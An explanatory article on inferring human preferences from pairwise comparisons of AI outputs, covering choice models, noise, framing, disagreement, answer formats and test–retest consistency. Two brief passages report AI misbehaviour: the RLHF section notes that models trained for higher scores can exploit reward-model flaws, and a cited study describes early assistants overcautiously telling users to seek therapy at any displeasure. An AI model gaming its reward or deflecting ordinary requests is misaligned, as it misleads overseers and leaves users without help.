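# Measuring what people prefer in AI outputs from noisy, framing-sensitive comparisons

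## What a choice between two AI outputs can tell us

In a pairwise comparison, a person looks at two options and picks one. Psychologists began using the method about a century ago to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the quality of handwriting. AI developers now use it to learn which of two machine-written outputs people prefer, partly because picking an output is much easier than writing an ideal one. But the same person may choose differently on another day or when the two options swap places, and different people may want different things. What we can conclude about people's preferences from these choices depends on why the choices vary and on the statistical model used to turn them into numbers.

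In some comparisons between AI outputs, one answer is better on the facts. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many chatbots. Asked about the South African president, one model names Jacob Zuma. The other, which the respondent preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa and recommends checking a recent source. Other comparisons can't be settled by looking something up. Lambert's (2025) textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One bluntly tells the user that they'll be fine and should run through the slides a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The other starts with sympathy, suggests one practice run and choosing one or two points worth remembering, and then gives the user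 permission to rest. Neither reply contains a mistake, so a respondent's choice is the only evidence of which is better.

Little of this reaches the record. LMArena (2025), which runs a public leaderboard of chatbots, released a dataset of 140,000 votes in which each row holds one choice. Simplified, and with invented entries, the rows look like this:

| Session | Vote in session | Prompt | Model A's reply | Model B's reply | Winner |
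|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0412 | 1 | Panicking about a presentation | warm | blunt | model_a |
| 0412 | 2 | Which slide should I cut? | names one | asks to see them | tie |
| 0977 | 1 | How can I sleep better? | one sentence | long list | model_b |

The winner column can also record a vote that both replies are bad. None of the fields LMArena describes shows why a voter made a choice or how much better one reply was than the other.

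Developers use such records to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. The developer first trains a language model that can follow a user's questions. The developer then collects human choices and uses them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, higher for replies that people would be more likely to choose. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started, because training for higher scores can lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward model. RLHF is now one of several training stages, and it mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify in writing, such as the warmth or bluntness of a reply.

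Leaderboards use the same sort of data but count each vote as a win for one model over another, whatever the prompt was. A third use is research on contested judgements, where people score or compare outputs for harmfulness, neutrality or tact. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, reanalysed a dataset in which respondents rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the most inconsistent respondents reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The majority verdict can therefore depend heavily on whose answers are counted, though this doesn't show that the remaining respondents were right.

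### From choices to utilities

Suppose each reply has a value to a given respondent that nobody can observe directly. This value is the reply's latent utility, written uA for the warm reply and uB for the blunt one. If the respondent always chose the reply with the higher utility, they would never contradict themselves. But people do contradict themselves, and Thurstone started from this fact in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). An observer who judges the same two specimens more than once gives different answers, so the impression a specimen makes must fluctuate around some typical value.

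Put in modern notation, the respondent's impression of the warm reply at the moment of choice is uA + εA, where εA is random noise, and the impression of the blunt reply is uB + εB. The respondent picks the warm one when

uA + εA > uB + εB, or equivalently εB − εA < uA − uB.

How often that happens depends on the utility difference and on how the noise is distributed. So

P(A chosen over B) = F(uA − uB),

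where F, the link function, is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 as the difference grows. In the usual versions it passes through one half where the utilities are equal. This is the random utility model.

Choosing a shape for the noise fixes the curve. The most common choice gives the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and a 1952 one by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Its curve is the logistic function:

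P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uA − uB)).

Rearranging the equation gives the utility difference as the log-odds of the choice, ln(P / (1 − P)). If the warm reply wins 70% of the time, its odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and the estimated utility difference is the natural logarithm of 2.33, or 0.85. A standard reward model uses the same equation but replaces the separate utilities with a learned function of the prompt and the reply, so it can also score replies no respondent has seen.

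Thurstone used the normal distribution instead. In the simplest version of the law, the impressions of both options fluctuate independently and by the same amount, with standard deviation σ, and

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((uA − uB) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. With σ as the unit, a 70% share converts to a difference of 0.74.

| Share choosing A | Difference, logistic | Difference, normal (σ = 1) |
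|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.81 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.29 |
| 100% | no finite value | no finite value |

The columns are in different units, so 0.85 and 0.74 do not conflict. Up to a 70% share, the two curves differ almost entirely by a scale factor of about 1.14, but by 99% the ratio grows to 1.40. The choice of curve therefore matters mostly for lopsided pairs. A single pair's share cannot show which curve fits better, because either can reproduce any share between 0 and 100%.

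Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that every RLHF algorithm assumes, explicitly or implicitly, some model of how people choose, and that a model that describes people badly risks a bad estimate of what they value. Thurstone called the resulting scale "at best an artificial construct".

### What the scale leaves open

The equation contains only the difference uA − uB. Utilities of 2.85 and 2 predict the same choices as utilities of 102.85 and 102, so no number of comparisons can show which pair is correct. Fang and colleagues list two common fixes, which are to make all the utilities sum to zero or to set one option's utility to zero and measure the rest from there. LMArena uses a version of the second when it holds one older model's score at 1114. The zero point is a convention in either case, so a positive score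 doesn't mean that a reply is good. A respondent who picks the warm reply may think both replies are useless.

The unit is also conventional, and this causes more trouble because the amount of noise determines it. Suppose a respondent picks the warm reply 70% of the time, and that when tired, the same person has twice as much noise but likes each reply as much as before. The effective difference halves from 0.85 to 0.42, and the person now picks the warm reply only about 60% of the time. Someone who saw only the two percentages couldn't tell whether the preference had weakened or the noise had increased.

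Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* shows that two pairs can have the same preference rate but different gaps in quality. In its example, people judge three handwriting specimens, A, B and C, in rising order of excellence. Their impressions vary least for A and most for C, with each spread one and a half times the one before. It is then possible for 71% of judgements to favour B over A and 71% to favour C over B, even though the distance from B to C on the scale is one and a half times the distance from A to B. Anyone who assumed equal noise would conclude that the two distances were equal. AI outputs could easily behave this way, since people's impressions of a long technical answer may vary more than their impressions of a short one.

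When a respondent always makes the same choice, the data show which reply they prefer but put no upper limit on how strongly they prefer it. Suppose a respondent sees the warm and the blunt reply ten times and picks the warm one every time. Under the logistic curve, the probability of that run is 0.62 if the utility difference is 3, 0.94 if it is 5, and more than 0.999 if it is 10. A larger difference always fits better, so there is no finite best estimate. A very steady respondent who slightly prefers warmth would make the same ten picks as one who finds the blunt reply intolerable. The method therefore needs some inconsistency to estimate the size of a preference, even though inconsistency also makes comparisons harder to trust.

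### Noise, framing and disagreement

The noise in the equation can come from differences between people rather than inconsistency in one person. In Access Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden recalled building on the work of Thurstone and others to derive choice probabilities from a distribution of tastes, in which each person has a tipping point and these points differ between people. The same curve can therefore describe a group whose members each choose consistently. Thurstone recognized that moving from one observer to a group required an extra assumption, which he thought safe if the group was not split "in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of a specimen. People who judge chatbot replies may well be split in this way.

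Conflicting answers can have at least three sources. One is response noise, which is variation in one person's answers to the same question that no known feature of the presentation explains. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one respondent rated the same stock reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Those ratings are hard to reconcile with a settled opinion.

A framing effect occurs when people's choices change with some feature of the presentation, such as order or wording, that gives no reason to prefer either option. The same paper reports that one respondent rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safeguards at 100 for harmfulness, and a nearly equivalent request in different technical language at 0. The paper attributes the difference to surface wording, which is plausible. But with only one rating per wording, the difference could also be a mistake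 by the respondent. Identifying a framing effect requires many answers that shift with the presentation.

Disagreement means that different people hold different, stable preferences. For example, some people in a panic want to hear that they will be fine and should get on with it.

Three different populations can produce the same totals. Suppose 100 respondents each compare the two replies once. The software happens to show the warm reply first to 60 of them and the blunt reply first to 40, and 60 people choose the warm reply. In the first population, everyone chooses the warm reply with probability 0.6. In the second, everyone chooses whichever reply comes first. In the third, 60 people always prefer the warm reply and 40 always prefer the blunt one, regardless of order.

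| Number choosing the warm reply | Warm shown first (60 people) | Blunt shown first (40 people) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | about 36 | about 24 | about 60 |
| Framing only | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Disagreement only | about 36 | about 24 | 60 |

A dataset that kept only the winner would hold the last column. Recording the order exposes the framing effect at once but leaves noise and disagreement looking identical. To separate those, the same people have to answer again:

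| Share who repeat their first choice | Same order | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 52% | 52% |
| Framing only | 100% | 0% |
| Disagreement only | 100% | 100% |

(The 52% is the chance of picking warm twice, 0.36, plus the chance of picking blunt twice, 0.16.)

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of the point about repeats. The lasting part of disagreement is the probability that two different people give conflicting answers minus the probability that one person gives conflicting answers on two occasions. This gap equals τ/2, where τ is the variance between people in their average answer, with the two choices coded as +1 and −1. With a 60/40 split, two different people conflict 48% of the time. If individuals also contradict themselves 48% of the time, the gap is zero and all the disagreement is noise. If they contradict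 themselves 20% of the time, 28 points reflect lasting differences, and if they never do, all 48 points do. The proof assumes that the second answer does not depend on the first, so respondents who remember and repeat an earlier choice will look more settled than they are.

The formula has no separate term for framing, and the two tables show why that matters. If every respondent sees the repeat in the original order, people who always pick the first reply appear to have perfectly settled preferences, and the framing effect looks like disagreement. If the software randomizes the order again for each repeat, with the same 60/40 odds, and nobody records it, these people match their earlier choice 52% of the time and their answers look like noise. Distinguishing the three populations requires repeats in which the order changes and the change is recorded.

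A forced choice can also hide people who have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues assume that such people in effect toss a coin. If 60 of 100 people choose the warmer output, then on that assumption as many as 80 could be indifferent, with 40 of them choosing it by chance and the other 20 votes coming from people who want warmth. Repeating the comparison cannot distinguish indifferent people from those who waver because their preference is weak, but giving people the option to abstain can.

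Noise, framing effects and real disagreement need different remedies. Collecting more answers averages out noise, but it doesn't remove a framing effect if every new respondent sees the same frame. Where people truly disagree, the average describes a compromise that some of them would reject. Few public datasets make it possible to tell which of these is present. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue entry for the LMArena votes, notes that prompts almost never recur across pairs of models, so two answers to the same question are rare. *Whose Gold?* (2026) set out to compare groups of respondents and found that PRISM gives each conversation to a single participant, while HelpSteer2 doesn't include respondent identities. MultiPref was an exception, with answers from two crowdworkers and two screened experts for each of 10,461 comparisons. That is enough to show that people differ, but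 estimating how much of the difference lasts also requires the same person to answer the same comparison twice.

Even ideal repeats would miss one kind of conflict. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one respondent may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each would answer consistently, in any order and on any day, so they would appear to have opposed preferences between the replies to the nervous presenter. They might actually agree about both replies but have interpreted the question differently.

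## Writing the question and choosing the answer format

Telling respondents what to judge is the easiest way to keep them from answering different questions. Asked "Which reply is better?", each person weighs accuracy, warmth and length as they like, and asking "Which is more helpful?" narrows this only a little. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the remedy for conflicting answers depends on why people disagree. A developer can adapt the model to each user if people want different replies, but needs to fix the question if they understand a word like "helpful" differently.

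Some developers define the quality they want rated. The instructions in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) tell respondents to score helpfulness from 0 to 3 by how well a reply solves the user's problem, and to ignore safety and morality. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but someone still has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that many early models told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. The researchers decided that they had trained too hard for harmlessness, and partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They could adjust the mix because they had separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness, not just votes for the "better" reply overall.

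Another approach is to ask people which answer they would prefer to receive themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, did this without suggesting that a more personal answer was better. This wording suits questions of tone, such as the replies to the nervous presenter, but it suits factual questions less well because people may like a fluent answer that is wrong.

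### Whose interests the respondent has in mind

"Which would you rather receive?" is about the respondent's own interests. "Which is better for this user?" requires guessing a stranger's interests, and "Which should the chatbot send?" requires choosing a policy. Someone who would enjoy the blunt reply may still think it too risky to send to everyone who panics. Respondents who know that their answers train an AI system may answer the policy question even when asked a different one.

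The best evidence for this comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), each participant responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, with the participant's share ranging from $1 to $6. One group of 110 people knew that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session. A control group of 103 heard nothing about training. The first group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3).

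People training an AI they would face themselves might have rejected unfair offers to get a better deal next time. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore told 107 people that only others would face the AI. These people rejected unfair offers about as often as those training an AI for themselves, and both groups did so more often than the control group. Participants gave up little by rejecting an unfair offer, at most 15 cents, because they earned only 5% of the result of one random round. The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, which may have made them feel watched.

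*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) reported five experiments by the same team. People who had trained an AI kept rejecting more unfair offers in a later session, even after learning that their answers no longer trained anything. Their motive is unclear, but Kool suggested in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (Washington University in St. Louis) that they may have fallen back on a natural dislike of unfair offers without thinking about the consequences. Treiman, Ho and Kool found some support for this in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025). Participants rejected unfair offers even when accepting them would have earned more money both immediately and later.

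The participants in these experiments didn't compare chatbot replies, so the results don't show how large the effect would be in that setting. But they give a reason to expect that some respondents who would rather receive the blunt reply will vote for the warm one if they think their vote helps train a chatbot to treat everybody that way. Hiding the purpose from respondents would be hard to reconcile with informed consent. A developer can instead tell every respondent the same thing about training and say whose interests should count.

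### Steering respondents towards a model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to express their values in the way the learning algorithm assumes, without changing the values themselves. To know what participants valued, the researchers taught them a game with fixed scoring rules. In the simplest version, a car on a grid loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the game. Participants watched pairs of short drives and chose between them.

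The partial-return model predicts that people tend to prefer the drive that earns more points while they watch, whereas the regret model predicts that they tend to prefer the drive that gives up fewer points compared with the best possible play. In an invented example, the car starts five moves from the goal. Drive A spends three moves picking up two coins and ends six moves from the goal. Drive B heads straight for the goal for three moves and ends two moves away. Neither car will pass any more coins.

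| | Drive A (coins) | Drive B (towards the goal) |
|---|---|---|
| Points during the drive | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Best possible points afterwards | 50 − 6 = 44 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Total | 43 | 45 |
| Regret (the best possible total is 45) | 2 | 0 |

Drive A's partial return is two points higher than drive B's, but drive B's regret is two points lower. If one point equals one unit of utility, the logistic curve gives an 88% chance of choosing A under the partial return model and an 88% chance of choosing B under the regret model. If someone picks B because it is good driving, an algorithm that assumes partial return will mistakenly treat the choice as evidence that coins are bad.

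The researchers tried three interventions. The first showed each drive's partial return or regret on screen, without telling participants to use it. This is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate those numbers would already know what people value. The second trained participants to work out the numbers themselves. The third changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", the partial-return group read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group read "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

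For each intervention, the researchers checked whether choices fitted the intended model better than the control group's did. They also estimated point values from the choices and tested whether a car pursuing those values would play well.

| Intervention | Intended model | People (intervention / control) | Choices closer to the model? | Better point values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the numbers | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
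| Show the numbers | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Train people | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, worse |
| Train people | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Train people, then switch games | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Train people, then switch games | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Yes |
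| Change the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Change the question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Change the question, game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Training in regret did not carry over to a new game. Participants learned the method with the car, then judged a spaceship's flights in a game with different points. Their choices fitted the regret model no better than the control group's. They reported more trouble concentrating and following the method than people trained in partial return, and the researchers suspect that the work tired them out. Untrained people also chose largely by regret, which left less room for improvement. The regret group's choices still produced better point values.

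The game with chance had tunnels that sent the car to a random place, so a good decision could end badly. For this game, the researchers added a third model, change in expected return, which measures how much better or worse off the car is after the drive, including the effect of luck. They wrote the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to choose this way. The question's only significant effect was to move choices towards the regret model. Developers therefore need to test how a new wording changes people's choices, because it may not have the effect they intended.

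The evidence for the wording effects is weak. In the first question experiment, the researchers excluded 33 of 60 participants for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, which left only 9 people per group. In the first training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining people may have differed in more than their training. They also changed the question to match the training, so the training results include any effect of wording. The significance tests compare hundreds of choices made by the same few people, which probably makes the p-values too small.

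Most comparisons of chatbot replies cover only a single reply, and according to the researchers, the differences between these models largely disappear in that format. The differences could return when respondents judge longer conversations. For example, one chatbot might calm the presenter immediately, while another asks awkward questions that lead to a better talk.

### What the buttons record

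A forced choice makes respondents look for small differences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) left out an "equally good" option for this reason, although respondents could say that neither reply was valid. Even so, conflicting answers averaged out to roughly zero, effectively a tie, in 22% of the samples, and the researchers dropped these samples before training.

If raters have a tie button, the result depends on how the developer counts ties. Suppose 40 people choose the warm reply, 20 choose the blunt one and 40 call it a tie. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, counts each tie as half a win, which would give the warm reply 60%, while ignoring the ties would give it 67%. Developers who train reward models often ignore ties. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) removed "equal" answers because their training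 method couldn't learn from them. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) filters out comparisons that its model infers are ties. Some statistical models can use ties, but only if the dataset keeps them.

A tie can mean that both replies are good, that both are useless or that the respondent can't tell which is better. These meanings need separate buttons, since only the first two are judgements about the replies. Adding one of these buttons may also change the other answers. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which responses shifted dramatically when "I don't know" was added as an option.

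Graded answers, such as "slightly better" and "much better", also record how strong a preference feels. This may add little when ranking models. *Command A* found that using the full five-point scale left the rankings unchanged, although it made respondents more confident in their answers. The grades may help more in training. When Wang and colleagues weighted each comparison 1, 2 or 3 by strength of preference, their reward model's score on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two replies, rose from 91.5 to 92.7, but another way of using the same grades brought no gain.

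People may also be surer of their strong preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who first said "much better" favoured the same reply again in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%), against 17 of 29 (58.6%) for "slightly better". The researchers then used only the stronger preferences to test models, but with so few comparisons, the gap could easily be chance.

In best–worst choice, respondents see several options and pick the best and the worst. With four replies, picking A as best and D as worst settles five of the six pairs, leaving B against C. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) scores each item by subtracting the times it was picked as worst from the times it was picked as best, then dividing by the times it appeared. An item picked as best six times and worst twice in ten appearances scores 0.4. The format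 is efficient for short texts, but people must keep four replies in mind, and the five results come from only two decisions.

### Rating replies separately

Respondents can also score each reply on its own. This was the usual way to evaluate machine-written text when *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) argued that averaging the scores can misrepresent what people prefer. Suppose one person gives the warm reply 90 out of 100 and the blunt one 40, while two others give the warm reply 50 and the blunt one 60. The warm reply wins on average, 63 to 53, although two of the three people prefer the blunt one. That might be fair if the first person cares five times as much as each of the others. But they may just use more of the scale, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which is true.

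Giving everyone the same scale doesn't solve this. They argue that the average is meaningful only if people agree on the best and worst possible outcomes and on the score for each. A translator can fix the ends of the scale by looking at a perfect translation and a terrible one, but someone rating replies to a nervous presenter can't fix the top end this way because there is no single perfect reply.

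Whole-number scales also force respondents to round, which can reverse the ranking of two models even with one respondent. Suppose someone who always rounds up values both of one model's replies at 3.0 and the other model's replies at 2.1 and 3.1. The first model's ratings average 3 and the second's average 3.5, although the first has the higher true average, 3.0 against 2.6.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also criticized comparisons, because a model can win most of its comparisons and still be the worse choice if it occasionally fails catastrophically. They proposed showing people outputs from two models and asking each person how likely they would be to prefer one model over the other. For stories written by GPT-3 models, this method recovered all five rankings the researchers expected, while five-point ratings recovered two. The expected rankings rested partly on the assumption that larger models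 write better stories.

Ratings can miss differences that people notice side by side. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, respondents rated two replies and then compared them. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference for one reply. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that comparisons make finer distinctions, which is plausible because the rating scale had only five levels. However, their method can make random answers look consistent. They gave each pair to three to five respondents and kept the three most similar answers. If nobody had a preference and everyone randomly called one reply "slightly better", three respondents would all agree 25% of the time. With four respondents, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three would always agree.

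In a later test with more controls, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts both rated and compared Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. The experts' rankings agreed more when derived from comparisons (0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when derived from ratings (0.697), even when the number of judgements was equalized. The ratings were still useful, because paintings on which experts agreed could fix the ends and middle of a common scale. Agreement doesn't prove that a ranking is right, and results for paintings may not carry over to chatbot replies. For AI outputs, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) released ratings and graded comparisons of the same open-ended replies, with 25 ratings per reply, so researchers can now study the two formats together.

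### When choosing and scoring disagree

If ratings and comparisons differed only in how noisy they were, a developer could switch between them and collect more answers. But people can be consistent in each format and still contradict themselves between the two. This is preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, had 261 students choose between pairs of bets and later put a price on each bet separately. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) give one of the pairs:

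| Bet | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 97% | $4 | $1 | $3.85 |
| Riskier | 31% | $16 | $1.50 | $3.93 |

Students who chose the safer bet often named a higher price for the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

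Noise can't easily explain the clearest preference reversals. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose the safer of two bets all three times. He also bid 400 points for it each time, but bid 500, 650 and 550 for the riskier one. Repeating only the choices or only the bids would have made his preference look settled. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, which they reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

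Rating a reply is more like judging an option alone than setting a price, and people's preferences can reverse when they judge options together instead. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews these reversals, and *The evaluability hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) traces them to features that are hard to judge without something to compare them with. For example, a reader can see at once that a reply is friendly but may notice that it leaves out an important step only when the other reply includes it. The friendlier reply could then get the higher score when rated alone but lose a side-by-side comparison.

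Side-by-side comparison isn't necessarily the right format, because chatbot users usually see one reply, and a difference that decides a side-by-side vote may never matter to them. *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* argues that neither judging options side by side nor judging them one at a time is reliable in general, and that the choice should depend on the purpose.

Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons of AI outputs agreed on only 40.6% of 500 pairs. In about 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and in 14.2% they produced opposite winners. Different people may have given the ratings and the comparisons, so some of this may be ordinary disagreement. The format also affected which training method looked better. When people compared replies directly, a system that used comparison data improved on the original model by 11.2 percentage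 points, and one that used ratings improved by 5.3. When people rated replies separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively.

A developer who changes format halfway through a project may therefore mistake the effect of the new format for an improvement in the model. Before switching, they should have the same respondents judge some of the same replies in both formats, with half the respondents starting in each.

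### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose a developer wants to know which tone anxious users prefer, and plans to ask "Which response is better?" with one button for each reply. A more useful version would be:

> Imagine you sent this message the night before your presentation. Which reply would you rather receive?
>
> Reply 1, strongly · Reply 1, slightly · No preference · Reply 2, slightly · Reply 2, strongly · I can't judge
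>
> Tick any reply you would find useless.
>
> Your answers will help train a chatbot that other people use. Please choose what you would want for yourself, even if you think others would want something different.

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Better" becomes "rather receive" | The developer wants to learn about taste, and "better" also invites judgements of accuracy or effort. |
| The question describes a situation | People who imagine a calm afternoon may want a different tone from people who imagine panicking at night. |
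| "No preference" and "I can't judge" get separate buttons | Indifference is information about the replies, while confusion is a reason to check the question. |
| Respondents can mark a reply as useless | The winner of a comparison may still be a reply that nobody wants. |
| The choice has two strengths | The developer can check whether slight preferences are less stable, and can still combine the grades later. |
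| Everyone learns that answers train a chatbot | Respondents would otherwise make different guesses about the purpose. |
| The last sentence says whose interests count | People may otherwise vote for how a chatbot should treat everyone. |

The last instruction may not fully work, since the bargaining experiments suggest that people react to training partly out of habit or intuition. In a pilot, the developer can ask a few respondents to explain their choices and see whether they talk about themselves or about other users. Other purposes need different wording. To compare the two answers about South Africa's president, for example, the developer should ask which is more accurate and give respondents time to look up the answer.

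## Measuring how consistent respondents are

A developer can test how settled a choice is by asking the same person again. For example, a respondent might compare the warm and blunt replies on Monday and again on Thursday. The share of repeated comparisons that get the same answer both times is the test–retest agreement. It depends heavily on which comparisons the developer repeats, how long they wait and whether they swap the positions of the replies.

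### Designing a repeat test

People contradict themselves less when one reply is obviously better, so repeating only easy comparisons overstates their consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend drawing the repeats at random from every type of content. They suggest repeating 5–8% of what each respondent judges, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Respondents can meet both targets only if they judge about 200 items or more. Someone who makes 20 comparisons would have to repeat at least 15 of them to meet the minimum.

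When an item is repeated after a short delay, respondents may remember what they chose, and after a long delay they may have changed their minds for good reasons. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest placing at least 20 other items between the two showings, and waiting one to two weeks for the most thorough tests.

The order of the replies also needs to vary, because a respondent who always picks the left one will look consistent if the order is fixed. A developer can reverse the order in a random half of the repeats, record which ones were reversed, and compare the agreement rates in the two halves.

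*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency in a study of how similar chatbot replies seem to people. Eight people rated pairs of replies on a five-point scale, and each saw three pairs again at least 12 items later, with the replies swapped. Across the 24 repeats, the first and second ratings matched 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning, and they never differed by more than one point.

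The study also included catch trials, in which both replies were identical. The right answer was the highest possible rating, which people gave in 46 of 48 cases. Catch trials test whether people are paying attention, but repeats are needed to test whether their answers are stable. The same people changed between a fifth and a third of their ratings when they saw ordinary pairs again. When the question is about preference, the right answer to a catch trial is "no preference". If that option isn't offered, neither choice is wrong, although someone who picks the left reply every time is probably doing so out of habit.

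### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose a respondent has a usual answer to each comparison and departs from it with probability e, the error rate. Two answers match if both are the usual one, which has probability (1 − e)², or if both are departures, which has probability e². So

agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e),

and solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

| Test–retest agreement | Error rate |
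|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 28% |
| 68% | 20% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 5% |

The error rate is lower than the share of mismatches because an error on either occasion can cause a mismatch. Coin tosses would produce 50% agreement. Agreement well below 50% doesn't correspond to any error rate, and suggests that something changed between the two showings, such as the order.

The formula assumes that the two answers are independent, which may not hold if people remember their first answer. It also assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair, which conflicts with the random utility model, where people answer less consistently when two replies are close in value. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019), a theoretical paper on learning preferences from choices, allows the probability of a mistake to depend on the pair.

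If this second assumption is wrong, the formula can give an error rate well below the true average. Suppose a respondent never errs on half the pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. Agreement is 75%, from which the formula gives an error rate of 15%, but the true average is 25%. More generally, if the usual answer is the one a person gives at least half the time, the average error rate lies between the formula's result and the share of mismatches. The share of mismatches is an upper limit because 2e(1 − e) is at least as large as e whenever e is one half or less. The formula's result is a lower limit because the curve 2e(1 − e) bends downwards, so errors concentrated on hard pairs produce fewer mismatches than the same errors spread evenly.

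Respondents can also change their answers without making an error. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) distinguishes response errors from preferences that change with a person's circumstances. Someone who wants blunt advice a week before a presentation and sympathy the night before has made no mistake, but a repeat test would record a mismatch.

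### Chatbot replies after three days

The October 2026 study *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* included a small repeat test. After three days, ten people rejudged 75 pairs of replies to their own questions without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same reply as before 51 times (68%). The formula then gives an error rate of (1 − √(2 × 0.68 − 1)) / 2, or 20%. If some pairs were harder than others, the average error rate could be as high as 32%.

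| First answer | Same reply preferred again | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 15% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 29% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 20% |

The gap between "much" and "slightly" could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 37 percentage points. Coin tosses would match at least 17 of 29 answers 23% of the time. For all 75 comparisons, the interval for agreement is about 57–78%, corresponding to error rates of 13–32%. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the comparisons as independent when they came from only ten people.

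Ties also make the error rate uncertain. Respondents could answer "about the same", and although none of the 75 original answers was a tie, some of the second answers may have been. The researchers counted a match only when someone preferred the same reply both times, so a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" would count as a mismatch. They don't report how many of the second answers were ties, but 18% of judgements in the study's main data were. If the second answers had the same share, about 14 of the 24 mismatches would be ties. Agreement among the remaining 61 pairs would then be 84%, for an error rate of only 9%.

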